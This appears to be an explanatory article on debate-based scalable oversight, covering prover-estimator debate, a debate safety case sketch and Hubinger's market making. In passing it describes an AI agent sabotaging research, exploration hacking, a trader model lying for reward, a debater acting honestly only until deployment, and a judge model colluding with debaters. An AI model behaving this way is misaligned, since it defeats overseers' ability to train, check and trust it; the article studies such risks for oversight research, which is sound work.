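Suppose designers keep the weights of 1, 3 and 9, but the drug now counts as effective only if all 20 trials are sound. All 20 are sound, and Alice says so. Bob gives the claim a 40% chance and says there is a 60% chance that exactly one trial is unsound. By his estimates, each trial has a 97% chance of being sound, so he is off by only 3 percentage points on any trial Alice picks. She averages 0.4 points at the opening and 9 × 0.03 = 0.27 at the end, or 0.67 in total, so Bob now gains by doubting a true answer.

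The designers could fix this by making the weights grow by a factor of 20. The human verdict would then count for 400 times as much as the opening reward, instead of nine times. But the reward for answering correctly would be small compared with the points transferred over Bob's mistakes, so detecting it would take many more debates.

The 2025 post describes a stricter kind of stability, in which errors have to shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. For example, if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with perhaps 95%. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that such arguments exist whenever the claims at the bottom have enough independent evidence. The proof adapts John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts, which takes majority votes at every stage. A majority of three independent pieces of evidence, each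 90% reliable, is right about 97% of the time. The improvement disappears if all three rely on the same faulty data.

### Why a hidden flaw earns almost nothing

Brown-Cohen and Irving give an everyday example of an obfuscated argument, in which a programmer submits a code change with all its logic in one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are.

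Suppose Alice claims that a program is correct. The program has failed a test, so both players know it contains a bug, but neither can find it. Alice divides the program into ten parts and claims that each is correct. If Bob had to name the faulty part, he would have a one-in-ten chance of being right.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob can report what he knows. He gives the program a 0% chance of being correct, so Alice gets no opening reward. He then says that exactly one of the ten parts is faulty and that each is equally likely to be faulty, which gives each part a 90% chance of being correct.

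Bob needs to be able to say how the ten claims are related. If he gave ten independent probabilities of 90%, they would imply a 35% chance that the whole program was correct, which contradicts his opening figure of 0%. The protocol therefore lets him give a probability for every combination of answers. He gives weight only to combinations with one faulty part, so his figures are consistent.

Alice now has to pick a part and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too low or too high. If she says "too low", she has a 90% chance of earning 0.1 because the part is correct, and a 10% chance of losing 0.9 because it is faulty. Ignoring the round's weight, her average reward is zero whether she says "too low" or "too high".

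She could divide the part she has picked into ten smaller pieces and hope to hide the bug again. Bob thinks there is only a 10% chance that the part is wrong, so he spreads that doubt over the pieces and gives each a 99% chance of being correct. If the part is correct, he was wrong about it by 10 percentage points and is now wrong about each piece by only 1. With *q* subclaims in each round, Bob's error on a correct claim falls from 1/*q* to 1/*q*² after a second split. The error shrinks faster than the weights grow as long as ρ is smaller than *q*.

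Bob never finds the bug in this debate, just as he would never have to factor RSA-2048. Nobody refutes Alice's argument, but it fails because it earns her nothing.

### How Bob can keep up with Alice

This example is easy for Bob because every part looks the same. In a real program, Alice might notice patterns that he has missed. Suppose one part in ten is faulty overall, but three in ten of those that handle dates are. If Bob always says 90%, he is calibrated, meaning that his probabilities match how often the claims are true. But Alice can keep picking the parts that handle dates and saying "too high", which earns her 0.2 points on average before weighting.

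Bob's probabilities therefore have to be right for any group of claims that Alice can pick out, as well as overall. The proof uses a condition called indistinguishability. Bob's probabilities satisfy it if no test Alice could carry out can distinguish the true answers from answers drawn from his probabilities, except by a tiny margin on average. In the example, Alice can test Bob by picking out the parts that handle dates, and Bob can defeat this test by lowering his probability for those parts to 70%.

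The proof builds a strategy for Bob in this way, one correction at a time.

1. Bob begins by treating every combination of answers as equally likely.
2. If some test based on Alice's abilities can distinguish his figures from the truth by at least a margin δ, he shifts them in the direction the test indicates.
3. He repeats this until no such test remains.

Each correction removes a measurable error, so by a standard result about online gradient descent, a method of gradual adjustment, Bob needs at most 9 × 2^*q* / δ² corrections. For a single yes-or-no question and a margin of 0.1, that is at most 1,800. Each correction uses only abilities that Alice already has, so Bob needs a certain multiple of her computing power. In older recursive debates, he might have needed exponentially more computing power than Alice to find the flaw.

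"Comparable" computing power is a generous description of the result. The multiple does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but the published bound includes a factor of 8 to the power *q*, partly because Bob must track every combination of answers. For nine subclaims this factor is about 134 million, and for 99 it is far too large to be useful. The bound is therefore meaningful only when Alice splits each claim into a few subclaims, but arguments often become stable by drawing on many pieces of evidence.

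Nobody could carry out these corrections as the proof describes them, because each requires comparing Bob's figures with the true answers. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training still has to find it. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes training experiments in which the agents settled on degenerate strategies instead.

The result also depends on Bob knowing what Alice knows. A reader of the 2025 post asked what would happen if Alice knew where a flaw was and Bob did not. In the program example, she could pick the faulty part, say that Bob's 90% was too high, and earn 0.9 times the weight of the round. She would be rewarded for a flaw in her own argument that the program was correct. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar players with access to the same knowledge and methods, such as two copies of one model. He thought Alice should not be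 able to hide a flaw if Bob could also see her reasoning or the information she was given. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, he expected her to find arguments that Bob could not defend against.

### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees are easiest to state when the opening reward is worth 1 point, as in the drug example. The paper instead gives the human verdict a weight of 1, which makes the opening reward worth 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of times Alice splits a claim.

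The completeness guarantee applies when Alice can correctly answer the question and every subclaim that might come up, and when her argument is ρ-stable. She can then earn an average of at least 1 point, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. If each of these two conditions fails on at most 1% of questions, the guarantee holds on at least 98%.

Soundness means that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can limit her average score to the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. If she is right 70% of the time, for example, he can hold her to an average of about 0.7 points. Bob needs only the bounded multiple of Alice's computing power described above. The guarantee holds even if Alice's arguments are unstable or she splits an easy question into subclaims that neither player can answer.

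Only completeness requires stability, so Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the assumption as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If the assumption fails, Alice may get too little credit for a true answer, but she can't expect to gain from a false one against a good enough Bob. For some questions, Alice may know the right answer but have only an unstable argument for it, so the protocol would give her no reliable incentive to give it.

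Together, the two results mean that honesty gives Alice the best score she can guarantee. This describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. Alice can count on 1 point if she commits to answering correctly, but only about 0.9 if she commits to a strategy that is wrong on a tenth of questions and Bob responds optimally.

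The formal theorem allows for imperfect play. If all its conditions hold to within a tolerance ε, Alice answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. Two of the five ε's cover questions where she lacks a stable argument or can't answer a subclaim, one covers the imprecision in Bob's estimates, and two cover strategies that are slightly worse than the best available.

These conditions are strict. Suppose ρ is 3, Alice splits a claim five times, and the designers want her to be right at least 95% of the time, so that ε is 1%. The human verdict then counts for 729 times as much as the opening reward, and one debate that goes wrong could cancel the rewards from hundreds of correct answers. The theorem therefore allows Alice to lack a stable argument on at most about 14 questions in a million. The same limit applies to questions with subclaims she can't answer.

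Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average score to tell whether training has worked. A score well below 1 point would be a warning that she is answering incorrectly or lacks stable arguments. A high score is good evidence that training has worked only if Bob is playing well. In the drug example, Alice scored 2.2 points against a Bob who made mistakes, more than she could have earned from a correct answer alone.

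### A version in which honesty is always the best move

The guarantee has two limitations that Li and colleagues set out to remove. First, it holds only on average over many questions, so Alice might still profit from lying on a particular one. Second, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in complicated ways, so training would have to keep adjusting Bob as Alice changed.

Their protocol covers the same class of problems but does not ask Bob for probabilities.

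1. Alice splits the claim and says whether each subclaim is true or false. Her answers have to support her main claim under the agreed rule.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is. If ρ is above the agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random. The structure of the argument determines how likely he is to pick each one.
4. The players repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's verdict, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

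Random picking works here as it did with the published papers. If Alice falsely claims that most of nine drug trials support the drug and marks six as supportive, at least two of the six are lies, so Bob has at least a one-in-three chance of finding a lie if he picks one of the six at random.

Whenever Alice's claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim, so after *d* splits his chance of winning is at least 1/ρᵈ. For arguments like this one with five splits, this minimum is 1 in 243, and Bob would need about 730 debates to have a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. A full check would cover all 59,049 claims at the bottom of the argument.

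An honest Alice wins all of these debates if she has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims. Bob can follow the same procedure whatever Alice does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both players, although their payoffs are still opposed. The guarantee applies to each question separately.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it uses people's answers to questions but not how they reach them. If even the best available argument has a sensitivity of ρ at every level, Bob and the judge together must ask a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ. This limit also applies to prover-estimator debate. For an argument in which all 99 subclaims must be true, even two splits would require thousands of questions.

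### Where the players' interests still clash

Prover-estimator debate removes most of the incentive to discredit an opponent. Bob can't make accusations, and Alice can only say that one of his numbers is too high or too low. At the end, a person rules on one small claim, not on which player seems more trustworthy.

This depends on how developers carry out the consistency check. In the technical paper, the check is a calculation, but in the 2025 post, the judge decides whether Bob's old and new probabilities are consistent. If the judge were a person reading an informal argument, Alice could gain by making reasonable estimates look contradictory.

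The opening reward still gives Bob a reason to disbelieve Alice, because each percentage point of doubt improves his score by a hundredth of a point whether or not her answer is correct. When she is right and has a stable argument, he loses at least ρ times as much in the later checks as he gains from doubting her. When the argument is too sensitive for the weights, as with the 20 trials, his incentive to doubt true answers returns.

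Alice has an incentive to look for subjects that Bob misjudges. This is useful when his mistakes bear on the question, because it forces him to correct them. But she earns the points whether or not her own answer was right, and the later rounds are worth far more points than the opening reward. While Bob is still poorly trained, she could earn most of her points by asking him confusing questions. A model trained as Alice might therefore get better at finding subjects that another model misjudges than at answering the original question.

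She can exploit people's blind spots in the same way. Another reader of the post imagined judges who always rate claims with a negative tone as improbable. Alice could choose subclaims for which this bias makes people's verdicts inconsistent. Bob would then have to either predict those verdicts and contradict himself, or keep his estimates consistent and have the final verdict go against him. Irving agreed that systematic bias could undermine the protocol. He described debate as a faster way to run a large procedure made up of human judgements, so if people's biases would lead the full procedure to a bad answer, the faster version cannot be relied on to correct it.

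## Whether prover-estimator debate can be used in training

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate depends on two conditions that nobody has shown to hold in practice. First, honest answers must have stable arguments, or the prover will not reliably get credit for them. Second, training must bring both players close to the equilibrium in the theorem, which the first published attempt did not do.

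### Arguments that need every step

The standard way to break up a calculation or a proof is to cut it in half. The whole is correct if both halves are, and the debaters can keep cutting until they reach single steps. This works for any calculation, but the argument is very unstable because Bob can spread his doubt over the two halves as he did over the 20 drug trials. Each cut halves his error, so after ten cuts it is 1/1,024 of its original size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρᵈ, which here is also 1,024. Debate would then work about as well as checking one of the proof's 1,024 steps at random.

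This problem arises only when the correct answer to such a question is that there is no flaw. If a proof contains a single false step and Alice knows which it is, Bob can make the proof look sound only by being just as wrong about that step. The protocol can therefore reward Alice much more easily for pointing out a bug in a program than for truthfully saying that it has none.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions fall into two groups. Debaters could use formal proofs, checked by a program such as Lean, for claims that need precise reasoning, and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence.

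Some questions may not fit either group. When the protocol appeared, one reader gave the example of whether the largest person in the world is a man. The answer is very probably yes if men tend to be even slightly larger than women, and very probably no if they tend to be slightly smaller. A tiny change in one estimate therefore reverses the conclusion, even though the question doesn't resemble a mathematical proof.

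### Why the evidence must be independent

Majority voting can make an argument far more stable. Suppose nine sound pieces of evidence support a claim. If the claim needs all of them, ρ is 9. If it needs only a majority, Bob has to doubt five at once, and ρ falls to 1.8. With five rounds of splitting, ρᵈ is 59,049 in the first case and about 19 in the second.

But voting doesn't help if all the evidence relies on the same faulty data. Alice chooses the evidence, so a dishonest Alice would look for cases like this.

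Independence therefore matters for safety, even though stability does not. The soundness guarantee protects against false subclaims, but it assumes that the rule for combining them is valid. If nine studies really found that a drug works, but all of them used the same faulty data, Bob has no false subclaim to doubt and the rule produces a false conclusion. Somebody has to know that the evidence is independent before it is combined by vote. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a human judge could determine independence for even three pieces of evidence, and left the question open.

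Alice also can't simply add redundancy to her argument. Rewriting a calculation as a polynomial, as in one of Chen and colleagues' single-prover methods, would make many delicate arguments stable, but it would also create subclaims that Alice can't answer, and the completeness guarantee requires her to know the answers.

The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one subclaim is given the answers to others), which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the project, found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

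### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who helped discover obfuscated arguments, admired the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but did not think it should change anyone's view of the problem much. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes had wanted a way to avoid being fooled while still accepting a certain class of honest arguments, and she did not think the protocol achieved this in her original examples.

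RSA-2048 is an example of what she meant. If Alice claims that the number is prime, Bob can deny her any reward without finding a factor, so the dishonest argument fails. The honest argument relies on a proof that the quick test for primes works, and every step of that proof has to hold. This argument is also unstable, so the protocol may give an honest Alice no credit for it. But mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly see whether a step in the proof is right, whereas nobody can see which range contains a factor. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could use this kind of knowledge to accept long, delicate arguments when the debaters know where to look for mistakes.

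Brown-Cohen and colleagues largely accept this limit, acknowledging that the protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments when both are unstable, and so rejects both. They disagree with Barnes mainly about how much of an advance the protocol is. A protocol that never rewards obfuscation is an advance for safety, but its usefulness depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

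The developers and Barnes agreed that better experiments were needed. The developers thought that most studies since 2020 had been too small to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a test of whether they reach the right answer very reliably, not just somewhat better than a baseline. Another participant suggested debating whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the book. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It is unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate, which makes it a good test of how often stable arguments exist.

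### Errors in human judgement

A human judges even stable arguments, so systematic human bias can still undermine the protocol. Irving considered this a serious problem for companies that plan to use AI to automate safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety method will work.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* distinguishes random human errors, which should cancel out during training, from systematic ones, which would not. Developers could look for systematic errors by holding trial debates on questions with known answers, but people may make different mistakes on questions whose answers nobody can check. In the sketch, a model also simulates the human judge for most of training. That model could misrepresent people's judgements, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. One proposed remedy is to let debaters block kinds of claims that people are known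 to misjudge.

Random errors may do more harm than this suggests. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters who must learn how the judge decides from its verdicts. In one example, debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face. If the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts at random points, they make at least 150 mistakes on average, whatever strategy they use. In other examples, each wrong verdict causes many more mistakes. These are worst cases for an ordinary exchange of arguments and do not cover prover-estimator debate. Still, they are a reason to test noisy judges before assuming that their errors will cancel out.

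### The first training experiment

Guan and Hou built the first version of prover-estimator debate that trained language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Alice and Bob started as copies of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model and then trained separately. Larger commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, filled the role of the human judge, checking the final claims several times and taking a majority vote.

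Training ran for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the models held three debates on every claim in a batch, and Bob then adjusted his probabilities to match the oracle's answers. Reinforcement learning updated Alice only in every fifth round. This followed Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.

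Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly below zero, and her behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, but Bob's scores still fluctuated heavily and Alice's reward stayed near zero with both. The largest model took four days to train for 120 rounds.

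A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. Alice's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and her next one had little to do with the first. Bob put every probability near 50%, although he could read the passage. Poor subclaims also made the oracle's answers less reliable, so Bob had worse material to learn from and Alice got a weaker reward.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because gradient-based training may be unable to find an equilibrium that rewards honesty. They are right that the theorem doesn't cover how to reach the equilibrium, but their experiment cannot show that this gap caused the failure. Their stated limitations include small models, shallow debates and a lack of direct training in how to split claims, any of which could explain the result. They had also planned to compare the protocol with a single model and with ordinary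 debate, but they report results only against untrained players, so the failure may not be specific to this protocol.

The schedule gave Alice only about 20 updates in 100 rounds, and each included a penalty for moving away from the original model, so it is not surprising that she changed little. With so little change, she had not converged on any strategy, although the abstract describes agents that converge on degenerate ones.

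The experiment also did not test the protocol's main purpose. Guan and Hou constructed no obfuscated arguments, and the oracle was much more capable than the players it supervised, whereas in scalable oversight the supervisor is less capable. The theorem assumes that Alice can answer her own subclaims and split a claim in a stable way. These models could do neither, and in that case the theory predicts a low score for Alice.

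Other experiments suggest that competitive training can work. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) also used QuALITY. The judge could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, and its accuracy improved as the debaters trained. This was an ordinary debate with a hidden text, so the result does not show that models can learn to estimate probabilities or choose stable subclaims, but it does make the dataset an unlikely cause of the earlier poor results.

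### Training the estimator to be accurate

In the original protocol, Bob loses exactly what Alice gains, so their rewards are zero-sum. Guan and Hou instead trained Bob on the Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). He does best on average by reporting the probability he believes.

Suppose Bob gives a true claim an 80% chance. In the original game, before weighting, he loses 0.2 if Alice says "too low" and gains 0.2 if she mistakenly says "too high". Under the Brier score, his penalty is 0.04 either way, so he gains nothing from her mistakes. He also has no reason to doubt a correct answer just to reduce her opening reward. Alice still earns points by finding claims that he misjudges, so she remains under some zero-sum pressure. But the payoffs no longer sum to a constant, and both can do well if she answers correctly and he estimates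 accurately.

In principle, this does not weaken the guarantees. Completeness holds against any Bob, and soundness requires that Alice cannot tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, however he produces them. In practice, a squared penalty does little to discourage small errors. An error of 3 percentage points adds only 0.0009 to Bob's average penalty, but can earn Alice 0.03 times the weight of the round. Bob could therefore have a good Brier score and still lose many points to Alice in the heavily weighted later rounds.

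The bigger problem is obtaining labels. The original protocol needs a human verdict only on the last claim, because it checks Bob's earlier estimates against each other. Training him on the Brier score requires the right answer to every scored subclaim. With nine subclaims in each of five rounds, that could mean 45 answers per debate instead of one. Many would concern large claims near the top of the argument, which people cannot judge directly. Developers would have much less need for debate if an oracle could label those claims.

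Labels may still help prepare Bob on questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues tried this in mathematics, using a much more capable model than Guan and Hou's. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when he was trained only to label them right or wrong, but he improved slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Estimating may therefore be easier to teach than honest persuasion, which is encouraging for a protocol that asks Bob only to estimate. Nobody has shown that the skill would carry over to subclaims without known answers.

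Guan and Hou propose to train Bob this way first, then freeze him while Alice learns, and finally train both together. Freezing Bob may not help much by itself. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, and took this as a sign that Bob has to learn alongside Alice.

### Opposed and cooperating learners

Li and colleagues expect their version of the protocol, in which honesty is a dominant strategy, to be easier to train than prover-estimator debate, but they have not tested this.

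Lechner and colleagues give an example of how opposed players can get stuck. Alice answers a yes-or-no question and supports her answer with one of two arguments. The first settles the question correctly whatever Bob replies, and the second leaves the verdict to his reply. Alice keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and drops any that loses. If designers choose Bob's strategy by how often he would lose to the best possible Alice, every strategy looks equally good, because that Alice always wins. Bob might then end up confirming whatever Alice says. A quarter of the time, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. She then wins every debate and never corrects herself. Lechner and colleagues avoid this by scoring Bob only on debates that he could have won.

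They also report a case in which opposed debaters can be wrong on half the questions even with this better scoring, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The case is artificial, since the cooperating debaters start out knowing the answers to all but one question. More importantly, these debaters share the goal of finding the right answer. Developers use debate because they do not know how to give a model that goal, so the result shows that opposition can reduce accuracy but not how to avoid relying on it.

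### What a safety case needs from training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2025, sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on such training. It imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work by producing false results. The developer has to show four things:

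- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, so that neither player could gain much even from a completely different strategy.
- The agent is rarely wrong at any such equilibrium.
- Its error rate stays low after the company starts to use it.
- The errors that remain cannot add up to a disaster.

A flat reward curve is not enough to establish the first of these. The players may have found the best strategies, but they may also be stuck or, like Guan and Hou's prover, have hardly learned anything. A capable model might also avoid trying a strategy to keep training from reinforcing it, which researchers call exploration hacking. One proposed check is to hold Alice fixed and see whether further training lets Bob lower her reward. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. The sketch treats reliable checks of this kind as an unsolved problem.

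Kenton and colleagues come closest to showing that training converges. They played versions of Alice and Bob from nearby points in training against each other, and found no consistent gains for either after about 40% of the run and no clear sign that the two were cycling through strategies. They had to cut the learning rate by a factor of four to keep the two-player training stable. Because they compared only neighbouring versions, their test could not reveal a better strategy that neither player had tried.

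Their game was also ordinary debate with a critic. Neither Google DeepMind nor the UK AI Security Institute seems to have published a training experiment with prover-estimator debate. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* also used proposals and critiques, and it tested a substitute for training that takes less compute, in which the models produce many attempts and keep the most successful. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic through self-play added little.

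Even after a successful training run, a model can behave differently once people start to use it. The sketch therefore has the developer keep running debates on the agent's answers and retraining it throughout its use. The final research paper would have to pass several further debates. This approach is suitable only where a few mistakes do little harm, so the agent works in an isolated data centre that the developer regularly resets.

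The sketch leaves the evidence for stability blank. It warns that models may know things from experience that they cannot turn into step-by-step arguments, which would make a good equilibrium harder to reach. It also notes that prover-estimator debate has no protection against a word changing its meaning between subclaims, the problem that cross-examination was designed to solve. The stated hope is that a later protocol will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

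## Market making: predicting the judge instead of beating a rival

Prover-estimator debate changes what each player has to do but keeps their payoffs opposed, while market making changes both the tasks and the payoffs. One AI model predicts what a judge will believe after hearing all the relevant arguments, and a second model offers arguments that would change the prediction. Neither model defends an answer of its own. Hubinger (2020) proposed the method in *AI safety via market making* as a variant of debate, hoping to get similar results from models that plan no further ahead than their next move.

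### How the two models earn their rewards

Hubinger took the idea from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens, so the price reflects how likely the event seems. If the price is $0.40 and a trader can raise the event's chance to 45%, the trader can buy shares and make them worth $0.45. If the price stays stable while such traders are active, no action open to them would change the chances much. Hubinger replaced the event with the judge's final belief, and the actions with arguments. A stable price then predicts what the judge will think once no further argument makes a difference.

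In the simplest version, the question has a yes-or-no answer. The model that predicts is the market maker (the party that sets the price in a market), and the model that argues is the trader. They proceed as follows.

1. The market maker predicts the probability that the judge will finally give to "yes".
2. The trader, which can question the market maker, writes an argument.
3. The market maker reads the argument and predicts again.
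4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prediction stops changing or they reach a limit.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a probability.

Training scores each round separately. If *p* is the market maker's prediction and *q* is the judge's final probability, the market maker's penalty is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

For any given *q*, this is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The trader's reward for an argument is how far the argument moves the prediction, in either direction.

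Suppose the question is whether a used car is worth its price. The market maker starts at 0.7. The trader points out that the car failed its last inspection, and the prediction falls to 0.4. The trader then adds that the seller has repaired part of the fault, and the prediction rises to 0.45. A third argument does not change the prediction, so the process stops, and the judge also settles on 0.45.

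| Prediction | Market maker's penalty | Trader's reward for the next argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.823 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 0.688 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.688 | – |

After training, the developers discard the trader and keep the market maker, which should now output 0.45 straight away. For questions that need more than a yes or no, the market maker predicts the wording of the judge's final answer instead.

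### Where the conflict remains

The two models' payoffs don't sum to a constant. If the market maker had predicted 0.45 from the start, it would have had the lowest possible penalty in every round and the trader would have earned nothing. If it had repeated 0.7 in every round, the trader would still have earned nothing, because the prediction never moved, but the market maker's penalty would have been higher. A good argument can help both models, since the trader earns a reward and the market maker's next prediction improves.

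The interests of the trader and the market maker still conflict in one respect. The trader earns the most reward when the market maker fails to anticipate an argument, and none when it anticipates every argument.

The two models are also rewarded for different things. The market maker is rewarded for accurately predicting the judge's belief, whereas Bob in prover-estimator debate has to predict whether a claim is true. The trader is rewarded for changing the market maker's prediction, whether or not the change is for the better. If the trader falsely claimed that the seller had tampered with the mileage, and this lowered the prediction from 0.45 to 0.15, it would earn 0.3. It could earn another 0.3 in the next round by exposing the lie and moving the prediction back to 0.45.

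Hubinger expected training to remove this incentive. The market maker predicts the judge's final belief, so once it has learned that the trader always exposes such lies, it should ignore them, and the trader will earn nothing by telling them. This works only if the trader can find a convincing refutation for every lie. Hubinger acknowledged that some false arguments might persuade the judge more than any true one, a problem market making shares with debate.

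No rival defends an answer, so the trader has no opponent to discredit. The closest equivalent is an earlier version of itself. Hubinger suggested borrowing cross-examination from debate, so that a later trader could question a saved copy of the earlier one. The later trader could expose a lie this way, but it could also profit by making an honest argument look dishonest. Even then, the earlier trader keeps the reward it earned when the prediction moved, so the later trader gains from changing the judge's mind, not from making anyone lose.

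Hubinger's market maker and trader are separate models, unlike Alice and Bob in Kenton and colleagues' debates, so discarding the trader may also limit the damage from any bad behavior it learns. Developers would lose this protection if they trained one model in both roles to save effort.

### Why each round has its own reward

Hubinger preferred market making mainly because it works with myopic models, which optimize only the reward for their current step. A trader that looked further ahead could release its information in small pieces to collect more reward over time. Katja Grace had earlier proposed paying a liar each time its information changed the buyer's mind, and Paul Christiano rejected her scheme because of this problem.

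Debate needs a weaker kind of myopia. A debater may plan several moves ahead within one debate, but it must not care about later debates. If it does, it might argue honestly during training so that developers will deploy it, and then behave differently. Hubinger thought this limit would be hard to check, because developers would have to find out how far ahead the model plans. In market making, any planning beyond the current step would be a warning sign, and that should be easier to detect. He proposed that the judge look for it with the market maker's help, using tools for inspecting what happens inside a model.

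Even a myopic trader does better to present one side first, so the process relies on later rounds to supply the other. In the car example, the trader earned 0.3 by mentioning only the failed inspection. If it had also mentioned the repair, the prediction would have fallen from 0.7 to only 0.45, and the trader would have earned 0.25.

Hubinger also thought, though not very strongly, that market making should cover more arguments than debate. Two debaters argue for the two positions they consider most convincing, whereas a trader can raise anything that would change the judge's mind.

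### The complexity results and what they ask of the judge

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that market making gives a limited judge much less help than debate. A debate judge only has to decide which side is right about a small disputed point, while a judge in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments presented. The commenter compared market making to NP, whereas debate reaches the larger class PSPACE.

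The critic's example was a judge who has to sum a long list of numbers but can add only two at a time. Two debaters can keep halving the disputed part of the list, as in the prime-counting example, but a trader would have to take the judge through every addition.

Hubinger answered by letting the trader use the market maker's own predictions as evidence. Suppose the list is 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, and the market maker wrongly predicts that the judge will say the total is 30. The trader points out that the market maker predicts 9 for the first four numbers and 22 for the last four, which add up to 31, and the judge can check that addition. If the prediction for one half is wrong, the trader can attack it in the same way when that half comes up as a separate question. The splitting ends at lists of a single number, which the judge can read. A market maker that leaves the trader nothing to exploit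 must therefore be right about lists of every length, and one argument is enough however long the list is.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), also by Hubinger, turned this into a general proof that market making can settle every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. If the judge can also handle references to texts too long to read, market making can settle every problem in R, the class of all yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in finite time. The updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* ranks market making without such references above ordinary debate and below debate with cross-examination. Several other proposals in which a person consults AI models also reach EXP.

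These results assume that the judge can solve any problem in P, that the models are optimal, and that the judge follows a strategy designed for the problem, considering only arguments in a few approved forms. In the discussion of the proofs, a reader argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so no real model would reach the equilibrium in the proofs. Another reader replied that knowing what a perfect model would do is still useful.

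The critic of the original post objected, more practically, that the judge has to treat the market maker's predictions as correct before training has made them correct, and that bad predictions could support each other. A trader could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing a prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend "2 + 5 = 8" by citing a prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. With longer sums, a judge who can check only the rearrangement would not notice that both are false. The proof avoids such circles because each argument relies on a strictly smaller question. Hubinger believed that a judge could in principle always insist on this, but the critic doubted that people could do it in practice. Half a list is clearly simpler than the whole list, but it is much harder to say what a simpler version of a moral or political question would be.

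### Whether the predictions would settle

The critic also doubted that training would reach the equilibrium Hubinger wanted, in which the market maker gives the right answer immediately and never changes it. The trader earns nothing at that equilibrium, so it could do better by being unpredictable.

The critic illustrated this with coins. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 coins show heads, and the judge must estimate how many do. Both models can see all the coins, but the judge sees only the one that the trader reveals in each round. The judge counts the revealed heads and assumes that half of the hidden coins are heads. If there is time for ten arguments and the trader reveals ten coins at random, the judge's final estimate will be between 4,995 and 5,005. The market maker cannot predict which coins the trader will reveal, so each revealed coin moves its prediction by about half a coin and earns the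 trader a small reward. If the trader always revealed the same ten coins, the market maker would learn to predict the result and the rewards would stop.

The market maker is also right to predict about 5,001, because the judge will probably end up near that number, even though the true answer is 6,000.

Hubinger replied that a properly myopic trader would not behave this way, because it would take the market maker's predictions as given and choose the best argument in response, without considering how its own habits had shaped those predictions. The critic asked how anyone would train such a trader, since revealing coins at random earns more in every round. Hubinger accepted that ordinary training would not guarantee the right kind of myopia and that it was unknown whether his proposed checks would. The critic thought debate had an advantage here, because one could probably prove that, with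 unlimited data and computing power, self-play in a zero-sum game converges to an equilibrium. Giving up opposed payoffs may therefore make the outcome of training harder to predict.

Even if the predictions settle, they may do so for a bad reason. A reader named Ofer imagined a first argument that changes the judge's mind and persuades the judge to read nothing else. Later arguments would then have no effect, so the predictions would stay the same. Ofer noted that debate seems to have the same weakness.

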